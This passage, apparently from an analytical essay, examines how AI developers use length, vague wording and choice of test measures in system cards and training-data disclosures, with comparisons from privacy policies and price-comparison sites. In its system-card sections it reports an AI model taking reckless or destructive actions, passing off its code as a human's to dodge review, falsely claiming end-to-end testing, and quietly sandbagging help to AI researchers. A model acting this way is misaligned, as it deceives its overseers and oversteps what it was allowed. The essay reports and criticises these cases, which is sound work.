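Most people do not search either. For *The biggest lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) had 543 people sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Of these, 74 per cent skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. Everyone saw the terms of service, but people spent an average of 51 seconds on them, enough to read about 210 words. The terms let NameDrop share data with employers and the National Security Agency. Another clause, quoted by Sovern in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*, made users "immediately assign their first-born child" to the network. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that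 93 per cent agreed to the terms and 98 per cent missed these clauses.

The people who refused the terms spent 90 seconds longer on them than the people who agreed. Reading the terms may have led them to refuse, in which case a company with unattractive terms gains from anything that discourages reading. Or cautious people may both read more and refuse more. The participants were undergraduates with little at stake, so the 98 per cent figure probably overstates what a regulator or a large customer would miss in a system card.

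Privacy policies have become longer. For *Privacy Policies over Time*, Amos, Acar and colleagues (2020) collected 1,071,488 English-language policies of more than 130,000 websites from the Internet Archive. The median length rose from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019, an increase of 74 per cent, although the paper describes it as a doubling. Median reading difficulty also rose by more than one school grade between 2000 and 2019.

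These longer policies still often failed to mention tracking. Another research team had found web beacons, tiny images that track visitors, on 94.6 per cent of the 10,000 most popular sites, but only 25.8 per cent of policies in 2019 mentioned them. About a fifth of websites linked to at least one other privacy policy, often Google's, and Amos and colleagues suggest that some sites left the description of tracking to the company that did it. In that case the information is public, but a visitor who reads only the site's own policy will not find it.

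New laws caused some of the growth. Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, followed more than 50,000 policy texts from 1996 to 2021 and found that average length had quadrupled since 2000. It rose significantly with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2018 and California's Consumer Privacy Act in 2020. Amos and colleagues found that policies containing the GDPR's vocabulary gained an average of 136 lines in the first half of 2018, compared with 15 for other policies. The GDPR required companies to explain more, so their policies would have grown even if none of them had anything to hide. A developer that uses one system card to satisfy California, New York and the European Union has the same reason to add pages.

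### The bad news in the Fable 5 card

The most serious finding in the Fable 5 card is arguably the one about biological weapons. Anthropic decided that the model did not cross its threshold for helping to make novel weapons, but called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". All of this is in the summary on page 3, and the evidence begins on page 19.

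In its launch post, which probably had far more readers than the card, Anthropic repeated the concern about well-resourced attackers to explain why Fable 5 passes most biology questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But the company left out how close the decision about the threshold had been.

The launch post is less informative about the model's own conduct. On page 4 of the card, after two mostly favorable comparisons with other models, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions" in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal workings indicate awareness that these actions are transgressive. The detailed results begin on pages 132 and 162, which someone reading straight through would reach after two and a half to three hours. The launch post describes the level of misaligned behavior as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, and doesn't mention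 the reckless actions. Both statements can be true, because misaligned behavior can be low on average and still include a few alarming cases, but a journalist who relied on the post would know only about the average.

In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), safety is the fourth of five main headings, after performance and science. This emphasis is not surprising, since a launch post is partly an advertisement.

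The Fable 5 launch post and the card's summary also did not mention that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help to people developing frontier language models, without telling them. Anthropic originally disclosed this in the card's introduction, around page 13, and expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. In the launch post, Anthropic listed three other areas in which Fable 5 hands requests to Opus 4.8, and promised that "users will be informed whenever this occurs". The promise was accurate for those three areas, but a reader could easily have concluded that Fable 5 had no hidden restrictions.

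Readers found the passage within a day. Willison quoted it on 10 June and credited Jonathon Ready with pointing it out. Researchers objected loudly, and by 11 June Anthropic had replaced the hidden restriction with a visible switch to an Opus model.

### Facts that span several documents

Someone who read all 319 pages of the card would still miss some of Anthropic's reasoning. In the card, Anthropic refers readers to the launch post for the reasoning behind its cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and to a February 2026 risk report for the reasoning behind its restriction on AI development. In the launch post, it refers them back to the card for the alignment results. The thresholds come from a fourth document, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

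In the summary of its September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It explained the change in one sentence, which cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, and referred readers to its August risk report for the discussion. Readers of the summary therefore need the August report to judge whether Anthropic raised the estimate enough.

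Companies have good reasons to divide material among several documents. A safety framework applies to many models, and copying it into every system card would make the cards longer still. A cap on the length of system cards could make the problem worse if companies met it by moving the difficult parts into other documents. Scattered material is less of an obstacle when the passage readers need is one click away, or when the company repeats the relevant limit beside each result.

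Long documents also make honest mistakes more likely. For about two weeks in June, the alignment risk was listed as "low" in the summary of the Fable 5 card but "very low" in the chapter being summarized. Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. The error made the model look riskier than Anthropic believed it to be, so it seems unlikely to have been deliberate. If the summary had understated the risk instead, critics would have had reason to suspect deception.

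### What long reports make possible

The hidden restriction is also an argument for long system cards. If Anthropic had kept the card to 26 pages and cut the paragraph disclosing the restriction, nobody outside the company could have objected so soon. One attentive reader with an audience was enough to publicize it.

If 200 specialists each read a random 5 per cent of a card, the chance that all of them miss a given page is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,000. On this view, the average reader's six hours hardly matter, because the specialists divide the work and tell everyone else what they find.

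Specialists tend to read the same chapters and skip the same appendices, so their coverage of a document isn't random. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card for Anthropic's November model, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) explains that after so many system cards he concentrates on what is new. That is sensible, but if other reviewers do the same, they may miss an old problem in a familiar chapter. Specialists also need to understand what they find. Many people could see that a hidden restriction was controversial, but a dozen of them might read "oversight consistency, condition C: 0.93" without realizing that it mattered.

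Detail lets specialists dispute a company's conclusions. Mowshowitz quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the November model on biological problems, including that 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished in time without it. He agrees that the model stays below the relevant threshold, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have crossed it. His complaint would have been much less precise if Anthropic had published only its conclusion.

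Some of the detail is embarrassing to the company. The table of contents of the Fable 5 card lists one example in which the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review, and another in which it falsely claimed to have tested its work end to end. A company that wanted to bury these incidents would be unlikely to describe them in the headings. It could have left them out of a shorter card without readers knowing.

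### Evidence from company reports

Accounting researchers have long tried to separate these two uses of length and difficulty. Feng Li (2008) found that companies with lower earnings tended to file longer annual reports that were harder to read, which suggests that managers were hiding bad news, though a company in trouble may simply have more to explain. To distinguish between these explanations, Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018) studied the calls on which managers discuss results with financial analysts. They used the complexity of the analysts' language to estimate how much of the managers' complexity came from the subject, and treated the rest as obfuscation. Complexity that came from the subject was associated with better-informed investors, and obfuscation with worse-informed ones.

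Aghamolla and Smith attribute complexity in disclosures of very good news to technical detail, and in disclosures of very bad news to padding. Their model also covers the cases in between. In the version that always has a solution, a manager with moderately bad news writes simply, because experts would recognise padding and assume the news was worse.

That last result is less encouraging for AI, because developers have less reason to fear experts' judgment than companies have to fear a fall in their share price. Developers can go ahead with a release whatever the experts conclude. The result also depends on experts being able to recognise padding, which they may not be if a system card is too technical or the crucial information is in a document they haven't read.

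In Aghamolla and Smith's numerical examples, managers also became more inclined to obfuscate when a simple account would have lost little information. A difficult passage is therefore more suspicious when its subject is easy to state.

### Signs of strategic length

An outsider can start by trying to write a shorter or plainer version of the disclosure. If the new version loses no information, the original was needlessly difficult, though the cause may have been carelessness rather than intent.

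Carelessness should affect good and bad news about equally. Suppose a card contains 40 test results, 30 comfortably within the company's limits and 10 close to them, and its summary repeats 16 results, only one of them close. A random selection of 16 would include at most one close result about 2.7 per cent of the time. Writers who chose by importance should have included more of the close results, so the imbalance would be even harder to attribute to chance. It might still come from optimism about the product, but it would be a reason to ask questions. An outsider could also count how often the limit appears beside good results and how often beside bad ones.

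It also helps to compare a card's growth with its contents. A developer that runs twice as many tests or has new legal duties can reasonably publish a much longer card, but a card that doubles in length without more results or more explanation of them is harder to defend. The comparison works poorly over a short series of cards, because new models are usually more capable, which tends to mean both more tests and more worrying results.

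Regulators can use evidence that the public lacks. The EU's AI Office, for example, could ask what information a developer's executives received before they approved a release. If the executives had a clear two-page account of the danger and the public got the same facts scattered across 240 pages, that would show the danger could be explained briefly.

A developer's reaction to criticism may be the most useful sign to outsiders of whether it buried a result deliberately. Once readers have pointed out that the result was hard to find, moving it into the summary takes little effort, so a company that buried it by accident has little reason to refuse. If the same kind of result turns up in an appendix again in the next card, the placement is unlikely to be an accident.

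## Vague wording that satisfies the rule

A patient reader can find a fact buried in a long report, but can only guess at one that a vague sentence leaves out. A college ranked tenth in the country can call itself a "top 10" college, and so can the college ranked first. Similarly, an AI developer that knows its training data contain copyrighted books can write that the data "may include" copyrighted material, which would be just as true if the developer had never checked.

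### Experiments with vague messages

The college example comes from *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021), which tested how well people guess the facts behind such claims. In the study, 158 people in Munich played a guessing game much like the one in *Complex Disclosure*, with secret numbers from 0 to 5. In one version, senders could name any range that contained their number, or stay silent. In the other, they had to give the exact number or stay silent.

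Suppose the number is 2 and the rule allows ranges. The sender's best message is "between 2 and 5". A sceptical reader guesses 2, because a sender with a 3 would have said "between 3 and 5", while a naive reader takes the midpoint, 3.5. Compared with disclosing 2 exactly, the range raises the naive reader's guess by 1.5 and leaves the sceptical reader's unchanged.

Senders with a 2, 3 or 4 most often sent a range from their own number up to 5, while those with a 0 or 1 most often stayed silent. The economists classed the 57 per cent of readers who hardly ever guessed the midpoint as sophisticated, and the other 43 per cent as naive. When readers saw a range or silence, they guessed, on average, about a quarter of the way up the possible numbers, but the true number was on average only 13 per cent of the way up. Readers improved over the 15 rounds but still guessed too high at the end.

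When senders had to be exact, those with low numbers mostly disclosed nothing, and the share of all senders who disclosed anything dropped from 75 to 52 per cent. Even so, naive readers' average error shrank by about a quarter of a point. Across all readers the improvement was 0.06 points, which could easily be chance. The improvement was a statistically significant 0.16 points when the economists left out senders who had played against their own interest, but they chose to exclude them after seeing the data.

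The main drawback of requiring precision is that people may choose to disclose nothing instead, and a disclosure mandate removes that option. Deversi and colleagues conclude that a law that makes disclosure compulsory should also require it to be precise. California's AB 2013, however, requires developers to disclose only a "high-level summary" of their training data.

Readers of these summaries have a harder task than the players did. A sceptical player could interpret "between 2 and 5" because senders with better numbers sent different messages. But a developer that only wants to protect trade secrets may use the same broad phrases as one that trained on pirated books.

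Requiring precision can also lead to lying, because someone who has to name a figure and doesn't want to reveal the real one may invent one. This game excluded that risk because its senders couldn't lie. *Communication-Enhancing Vagueness* (2022) reports an experiment in which biased senders advised readers and could lie. When senders could use vague messages as well as precise ones, they were more accurate overall and readers trusted them more.

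Outsiders can check very little of what developers disclose under AB 2013. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can confirm the size of a dataset, or whether it contains personal information, just by querying the finished model. A law that required exact answers but provided no way to check them might get some false ones.

### What the California statements reveal

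OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a short web page that covers all the company's systems together. Anthropic's document is longer. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI monitoring group the Midas Project, quotes many of its answers in a critical article (*Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*). Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, and Shen and colleagues describe other parts of the two documents. The table lists answers from one or both companies for each of the law's twelve topics.

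| Topic | What the companies wrote | What a copyright holder or privacy regulator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | OpenAI: public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers. Anthropic: the public internet and commercial providers | The kinds of source, but not which websites or sellers |
| Purpose of the data | OpenAI: to help its systems "better understand human language and the world" | Nothing about any particular dataset |
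| Number of data points | OpenAI: "trillions of tokens". Anthropic: "billions of tokens" | A rough scale at best |
| Types of data | Anthropic: text, images, human preferences, and safety and adversarial data | A photographer learns that Anthropic used images, but not whose |
| Copyright, trademark or patent | Anthropic: the data "may include" material covered by other people's rights | Almost nothing |
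| Bought or licensed | Both companies get some data through deals with third parties | That deals exist, but not with whom |
| Personal information | OpenAI: it takes steps to "reduce the amount" | That there was some to reduce |
| Aggregate consumer information | Anthropic: the data may include it "to the extent such information is present" | Nothing |
| Cleaning or processing | Anthropic: some detail on its methods. OpenAI: the steps to reduce personal information | Something for a regulator to ask about |
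| When collected | OpenAI: from around 2018. Anthropic: varies by model, with a reference to its system cards | For OpenAI, a starting date |
| When first used | Anthropic: no date | Nothing |
| Synthetic data | OpenAI: yes. Anthropic: mentions data it generates internally | That some data came from the companies themselves |

The most useful answers are the plain ones, such as OpenAI's "trillions" of tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). Anthropic's "billions" is harder to interpret. Johnston points out that Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on 15 trillion tokens. If Anthropic used a similar amount, "billions" is true, since 15 trillion is 15,000 billion, but most readers would imagine a dataset thousands of times smaller.

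Anthropic's answer about consumer information is true of any dataset, because every dataset includes such information to the extent that it is present. Its answer about collection dates refers readers to another document. Johnston checked the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the company's newest public model, and didn't find the dates.

The phrase "may include" left out much that mattered to copyright holders. Lawsuits had already exposed Anthropic's use of pirated book collections, and the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims about its training data. It had also hired someone in 2024 to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning. Johnston found no specific mention of either source in the disclosure. Authors would have learned far more about Anthropic's use of pirated books from the court records.

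Johnston also suspected that Claude had written the document. An AI-text detector called Pangram classed all of it as machine-written, and the file's title still contained the word "DRAFT". If he is right, the vagueness could as easily come from haste as from a plan to mislead. He then asked Claude to write a vague disclosure for an imaginary laboratory, giving it only the text of the law and standard industry practice. Some of the phrases were nearly identical to Anthropic's. Whatever the company's motive, readers can't learn much about it from sentences that someone could write without knowing anything about the company.

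Yet Johnston considers Anthropic's statement the most detailed of those compared, as do Shen and colleagues in their own comparison. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Google admits that some of its datasets include "aggregate consumer information and/or personal information". This is a more direct answer than Anthropic's, but "and/or" leaves unclear which of the two the datasets contain.

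Vague wording can also be a form of excessive warning, which Shen and colleagues compare with food labels. After the United States required companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, since companies were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting than for under-reporting. A developer that answers "may include" to every question similarly avoids the risk of a false denial.

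The questions are partly at fault. Copyright covers a drawing or an article from the moment someone creates it, so almost any collection of web pages includes copyrighted work. A plain "yes" from Anthropic would have been more honest than "may include" but wouldn't have told an illustrator whether the company had used her drawings. Shen and colleagues argue that to find out, she would need to be able to search the training data for a particular work. No current law requires developers to allow this. Dataset names and collection dates would at least give her somewhere to start looking.

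California's earlier privacy disclosures also had no standard form, and Shen and colleagues cite a description of them as "functionally useless". Researchers at two Californian universities sent formal requests for personal data to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. None of the replies addressed their specific request about training data, according to NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*. A vague public disclosure is therefore hard to correct by asking a follow-up question, unless the person asking can compel a reply.

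### How "high-level" became the standard

An early version of AB 2013 required "a description" of the datasets. According to Shen and colleagues, opponents complained that the bill's definitions were vague and that it gave trade secrets too little protection. Legislators responded by replacing "a description" with "a high-level summary" and by accepting general ranges for the number of data points.

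When a law leaves a term such as "high-level" undefined, the first companies to comply help define it. As of January 2026, the attorney general had issued no guidance on the level of detail, according to Sokhansanj (2026) in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. The same month, PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept closely to the "high-level" wording and stopped well short of describing particular datasets. A company that publishes later can point to these statements as normal practice. If it offers more detail, it gives competitors and claimants information they can't get about other companies.

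### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued on 29 December 2025 to block AB 2013, three days before the first disclosures were due. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to be constitutional. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. At this early stage he treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, which the government may regulate more freely than other speech, and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win.

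xAI appealed that month, as CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* records. (CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, supports the law.) The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, so even a ruling for xAI would leave the constitutional questions open. Meanwhile the duty to disclose remains in force, and xAI has published a statement of its own, which also lists broad groups of sources.

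The lawsuit could make disclosures vaguer even if California wins. The state's lawyers answer xAI's trade-secret claim by stressing that AB 2013 requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Sokhansanj notes that xAI's claim would be much weaker if the attorney general accepted OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements as sufficient. California therefore has a legal reason to defend a lenient reading of the law. A later attorney general who demanded the names of datasets would have to explain why the state had told a court that general descriptions were enough.

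Judge Danielle Forrest raised the opposite worry at the hearing, asking where the state's power to demand information ends. Defining "high-level summary" would help answer that question. Developers would also know how vague they may be. Some might then cut their statements to the legal minimum, but the emptiest statements would no longer comply.

### Reasons for being general

The trade-secret argument has some force. In its reply to the state, xAI said that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. A model's quality depends partly on the choice of data, and a company may have spent heavily to find a good source. Since AB 2013 doesn't allow redactions, a developer that wants to protect one source has to describe them all broadly.

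Trade secrecy can explain why a company doesn't name a supplier, but it doesn't explain every vague answer in the table, such as a conditional answer to a yes-or-no question. Competitors would gain almost nothing from learning whether Anthropic's datasets include aggregate consumer information, or that it uses trillions of tokens rather than "billions".

Security concerns can also justify some general wording. An attacker who knew which small websites a developer collects from could plant harmful text on them, and a precise account of a safeguard might help someone get around it. But CAIDP argues that removing certain training data is probably the best protection against a model's misuse for chemical or biological weapons, and that outsiders need to know about a developer's data to tell whether it has done this. A developer could disclose that it removed a category of dangerous material without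 listing what it removed. As Johnston complains, AB 2013 doesn't specifically require developers to address such material, so a developer could cover all twelve required topics in full without mentioning it.

The third reason, which developers are less likely to advertise, is fear of copyright suits. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that such suits have encouraged developers to be secretive about their data. In November 2026, two publishers and a group of authors filed three suits accusing the companies behind Grok of training it on pirated books, as reported in Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*. A developer that named the same book collections in a public statement would give evidence to the next claimant. This fear explains vague disclosures better than the other two reasons do, but it doesn't justify them well, since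 legislators who supported AB 2013 wanted to help with copyright problems.

### When vagueness is cheaper than precision

AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. The state would probably have to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, with a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. Private claimants can sue under the same law, but only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and they can't collect penalties. An author would have to show that she lost money because the developer didn't disclose that it used her book, which is much harder than showing that it used the book.

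Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally decide not to comply, because full disclosure could expose it to much greater liability under copyright or privacy law. Suppose a developer has 50 models covered by AB 2013, and a court counts the vague statement for each as one violation. The most it can pay is

50 × $2,500 = $125,000.

Anthropic's settlement was 12,000 times the maximum penalty for vagueness. Even if a developer facing a similar claim were certain to receive that penalty, being vague would save it money on average if a precise statement raised its chance of having to pay the claim by more than 1 in 12,000.

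The answer depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If each of a million Californian users counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion, and vagueness would be the more expensive choice. The answer also depends on copyright law. A federal judge has held that Meta's training on copyrighted books was fair use, although the authors suing the company say other rulings differ (Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*). If courts generally agree with that judge, developers will have less to fear from naming the books they used, but authors will be able to do less with the information.

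Shen and colleagues' argument is about disobeying the law, but it applies even more strongly to vague wording. A developer that publishes nothing has clearly broken AB 2013, but one that publishes a page of generalities may have obeyed it, and the state would have to persuade a court otherwise before it could collect anything. Popular AI reports that California's Justice Department has at least requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosures.

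### The European summaries

The EU requires a public summary of training data in a set template, so developers there have less freedom to choose how much detail to give. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) built a framework for grading these summaries and applied it to five. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and for Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI initiative, which received top marks throughout. The summary for Microsoft's Phi failed.

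Blankvoort and colleagues found no training data summaries to grade from the leading developers. OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one by March 2026, although the duty had applied to new models since August 2025. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about training data in other documents, but the researchers consider this far short of what the law requires.

The study argues that if small teams can write a good summary, rich companies can too. This is persuasive about the work involved, but less so about the risk of disclosure. Developers of open models often publish much of their data already, so a summary reveals little, whereas a commercial developer might be revealing its sources for the first time. The Commission also couldn't yet impose fines when the study was done. With no penalty to weigh against the drawbacks of publishing, companies would be expected not to publish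 summaries, although those that didn't might have had other reasons for waiting.

Since August 2026, companies have faced a maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million, which is closer to a large copyright settlement than to California's $2,500. A company that expects such a fine has a reason to publish something, but it has a reason to be specific only if the AI Office penalises thin summaries as well as missing ones.

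### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Vague wording has different effects in a safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they write. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework requires extra safeguards for models in that category, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

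The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the model without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the company had complied with SB 53. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI had said that it needs the safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

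The Midas Project and OpenAI disagree about whether the rule has one condition or two. The Midas Project says a "high" rating for cybersecurity is enough to require the safeguards, so OpenAI needed them. OpenAI says the rule applies only if the model also has long-range autonomy, which the company believes the model lacked. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and accused OpenAI of claiming ambiguity instead of admitting that it hadn't followed its plan.

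OpenAI may well have meant the rule to have two conditions from the start. The second condition makes sense, because a model that can write dangerous code but loses track of a long task is less likely to carry out a plan of its own. But the company published its explanation alongside the model that the stricter reading would have affected. If it had clarified the framework a few months earlier, readers could have judged the rule before knowing which answer OpenAI needed.

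The usual reasons for keeping a disclosure general don't apply here. Adding the words "only if the model also has long-range autonomy" would not have revealed a trade secret, helped an attacker or given copyright holders grounds to sue. The ambiguity may have been accidental, but it still helped OpenAI once the dispute began.

Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 has no similar rule for safety frameworks. Its exception for statements made in good faith might protect a company that says it complied under one reasonable reading of its own framework. A rule that resolved ambiguities against the developer would give companies a reason to write clearly, although some might respond by promising less.

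The California attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. If the state pursues a case like this, choosing between the two readings won't settle it. OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of completing tasks autonomously. Even if everyone accepted that the rule has two conditions, they could still disagree about whether the model met the second, because OpenAI also chose the tests.

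## Choosing what is measured and how it is reported

A developer that replaces a vague sentence with an exact number still chooses which number to give. A true and precise figure can mislead if it covers something that went well while the trouble lies in something nobody measured or reported. Sellers of computer memory did this around 2000. The evidence about how it worked is unusually good because the economists Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison obtained one seller's records.

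### Pricewatch

Pricewatch was a search engine for computer parts. A shopper picked a category, such as 128-megabyte memory modules of a given speed, and got a list of shops sorted from lowest price to highest. The categories specified a module's capacity and speed but not its quality, warranty or return terms. Dozens of small shops, which hardly advertised elsewhere, competed for the top places.

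Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, recorded the lists hourly for a year and matched them with sales at two shops with the same owner. Each shop sold a low-, a medium- and a high-quality module in every category. In one typical category these cost $67, $91 and $115 on average, and the shops used the cheapest to compete for a place on the list.

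Buyers of the cheapest modules were extremely sensitive to price. Economists measure this by *elasticity*, the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1 per cent. Ellison and Ellison's estimates for these low-quality modules ranged from −17 to −33 across four categories. In the typical category the elasticity was −25, so a shop that added 67 cents to the price of a $67 module would lose nearly a quarter of its sales. Falling from first place to seventh cut those sales by 83 per cent.

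Shops therefore had a strong reason to make the listed product cheap, however bad it was. People in the trade told Ellison and Ellison that most of the modules at the top of the lists were poor, although better modules sometimes cost only a dollar or two more wholesale. If the shop in first place had listed a better module for $2 more, it would have dropped about three places, because prices on the list were about 60 cents apart. By the paper's estimates, the lower rank alone would have reduced its sales of that module by more than two thirds.

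Once shoppers clicked through, the shops steered them towards more expensive modules. One shop's page compared the cheap module with better ones and showed how it fell short. Another preselected several upgrades on the order form, which buyers had to find and untick. The cheap module was very effective at attracting customers who then bought better ones. When a shop fell from first to seventh on the list, its sales of medium-quality modules fell by 66 per cent and of high-quality modules by 51 per cent, with the prices of both held constant.

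Buyers of the better modules evidently hadn't compared prices everywhere. Their choice between the two shops depended about as much on the rank of a module they weren't buying as on the price of the one they bought. The shops sold identical products, so fully informed buyers would have ignored that rank.

The sellers could gain even from shoppers who guessed every price correctly. A low listed price mostly attracts people who won't pay for an upgrade. When one of the shops was first on a list for 256-megabyte modules, 63 per cent of the modules it sold were low-quality, against 35 per cent when it was tenth. This gave the shops less reason to cut prices, which kept prices up. Ellison and Ellison found signs of both this effect and incomplete searching. The average markup was about 12 per cent, compared with the 3 to 6 per cent expected from the price sensitivity of the cheapest modules alone.

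Pricewatch fought back, most visibly over shipping. At first it ranked shops by the price of the item alone, and it became fairly common for shops to list a module at $1 and add $40 for "shipping and handling" at checkout. Pricewatch then capped the charge for ground shipping at $11 and added a column to show it. Many shops responded by charging $11, while others left the column blank or gave a range. One shop explained on its website that it packed ground orders last and they might take two weeks to arrive.

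Pricewatch later made shops report the shipping charge and ranked them by the total price, much as the annual percentage rate combines a loan's interest with its fees. This seemed to work for people who wanted ground shipping. But the total still didn't include faster delivery, and one shop charged $15.91 extra for a three-day service that cost it about $4 more to provide.

The sellers' motives are clearer here than in most cases of complexity, because pre-ticked upgrades have few innocent explanations. But the ranking also pressured sellers who would have preferred to list a decent module. AI developers could face the same pressure if readers compare only headline results, because a company that searches harder for dangerous behaviour will tend to find more of it and look worse than a rival that hardly searched.

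### When the law chooses the measure

A legislature could prescribe the measure, but disclosers can then concentrate on what they must report. The United States government began publishing quality scores for all nursing homes in 2002. Susan Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, compared these scores with unpublished measures of care and found that, after publication began, homes typically improved on the reported measures and got worse on the unreported ones.

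Disclosers can also change whom they serve. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published report cards showing death rates for heart bypass surgery. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon examining a patient can see risks that the adjustment misses, and can protect a good record by declining to operate. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere, and found that bypass surgery shifted towards healthier patients. The report cards also helped to match patients with suitable hospitals, but on balance spending rose and outcomes worsened, especially for the sickest. The study covers only the first few years, and later report cards may have done better.

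An AI law that required one fixed test of dangerous knowledge could have a similar effect. Developers might train their models to refuse questions like those in the test, but the models might still answer the same questions in another form. If a law made developers publish the number of harmful incidents per thousand customers, they might turn away security researchers, whose legitimate work looks dangerous. A fixed measure can still be worth having, since the nursing homes Lu studied did improve on the reported measures, but readers may infer too much from a good result about what was not measured.

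### The choices behind a test result

California's SB 53 mostly lets developers choose the measures. The table lists choices a company makes before it can put a figure in a system card, and shows how each could make a model look safer than it is.

| Choice | How it could flatter the model | What a reader would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Use one that safe and dangerous models both pass | What result would have counted as bad |
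| Model version | Test with safeguards on, or test an earlier version | Whether this is the version people will use |
| Tools and time | Give the model few tools and a short time limit | What a determined user could give it |
| Attempts | Count one attempt at each task | How the result changes with repeated attempts |
| Baseline | Compare it with a predecessor that was also risky | How it compares with a fixed reference, such as people working without AI |
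| Threshold | Set the limit after seeing the result | When the company set the limit, and why there |
| Failed runs | Count runs that crashed as safe | How many runs began, and how each ended |

Each choice can have an innocent explanation. Testing with safeguards on is appropriate for learning what ordinary users will encounter, and a team may use few tools because it ran out of time. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), says the aim of reporting is to let readers understand, trust and responsibly use the results.

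Tools matter because many tests no longer measure a model alone. As Anthropic explains in its engineering guidance, a test of an agent measures the model together with its *harness*, the software that passes it information and carries out its actions. With a poor harness, a dangerous model can look harmless. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers show their harness is at least as good as an established one. It cites the system card for OpenAI's o1 model, which included results on a set of programming tasks using Agentless, the best harness for those tasks at the time.

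The number of attempts can change a result even more. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in 5 per cent of attempts, and the company reports a failure rate of 5 per cent. A user who wants the instructions can simply ask again. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in ten is

1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40.

A company could truthfully report that the same model fails 5 per cent of the time, counting single attempts, or 40 per cent of the time, counting at least one failure in ten attempts. If the company's limit were 10 per cent, the model would pass when the company counted two attempts (9.8 per cent) and fail when it counted three (14.3 per cent). The hypothetical model that disabled its logging in 7 tasks out of 100 would do so at least once in ten tasks 52 per cent of the time, and an office might give it ten tasks in a morning.

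Real attempts may not be independent. If the model always fails on one request in twenty and never on the others, the failure rate is 5 per cent whether each request is tried once or ten times. Readers can't work out the ten-attempt rate from the single-attempt rate, so the developer has to measure it. The single-attempt rate matters more for a user who asks once and might get bad advice, while the ten-attempt rate matters more for an attacker who has time to keep trying.

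Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a trend. If each of five successive models fails 20 per cent more often than the one before, a company might describe every one as "similar to its predecessor", although the fifth fails about two and a half times as often as the model that preceded all five. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

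### Tests that a dangerous model would pass

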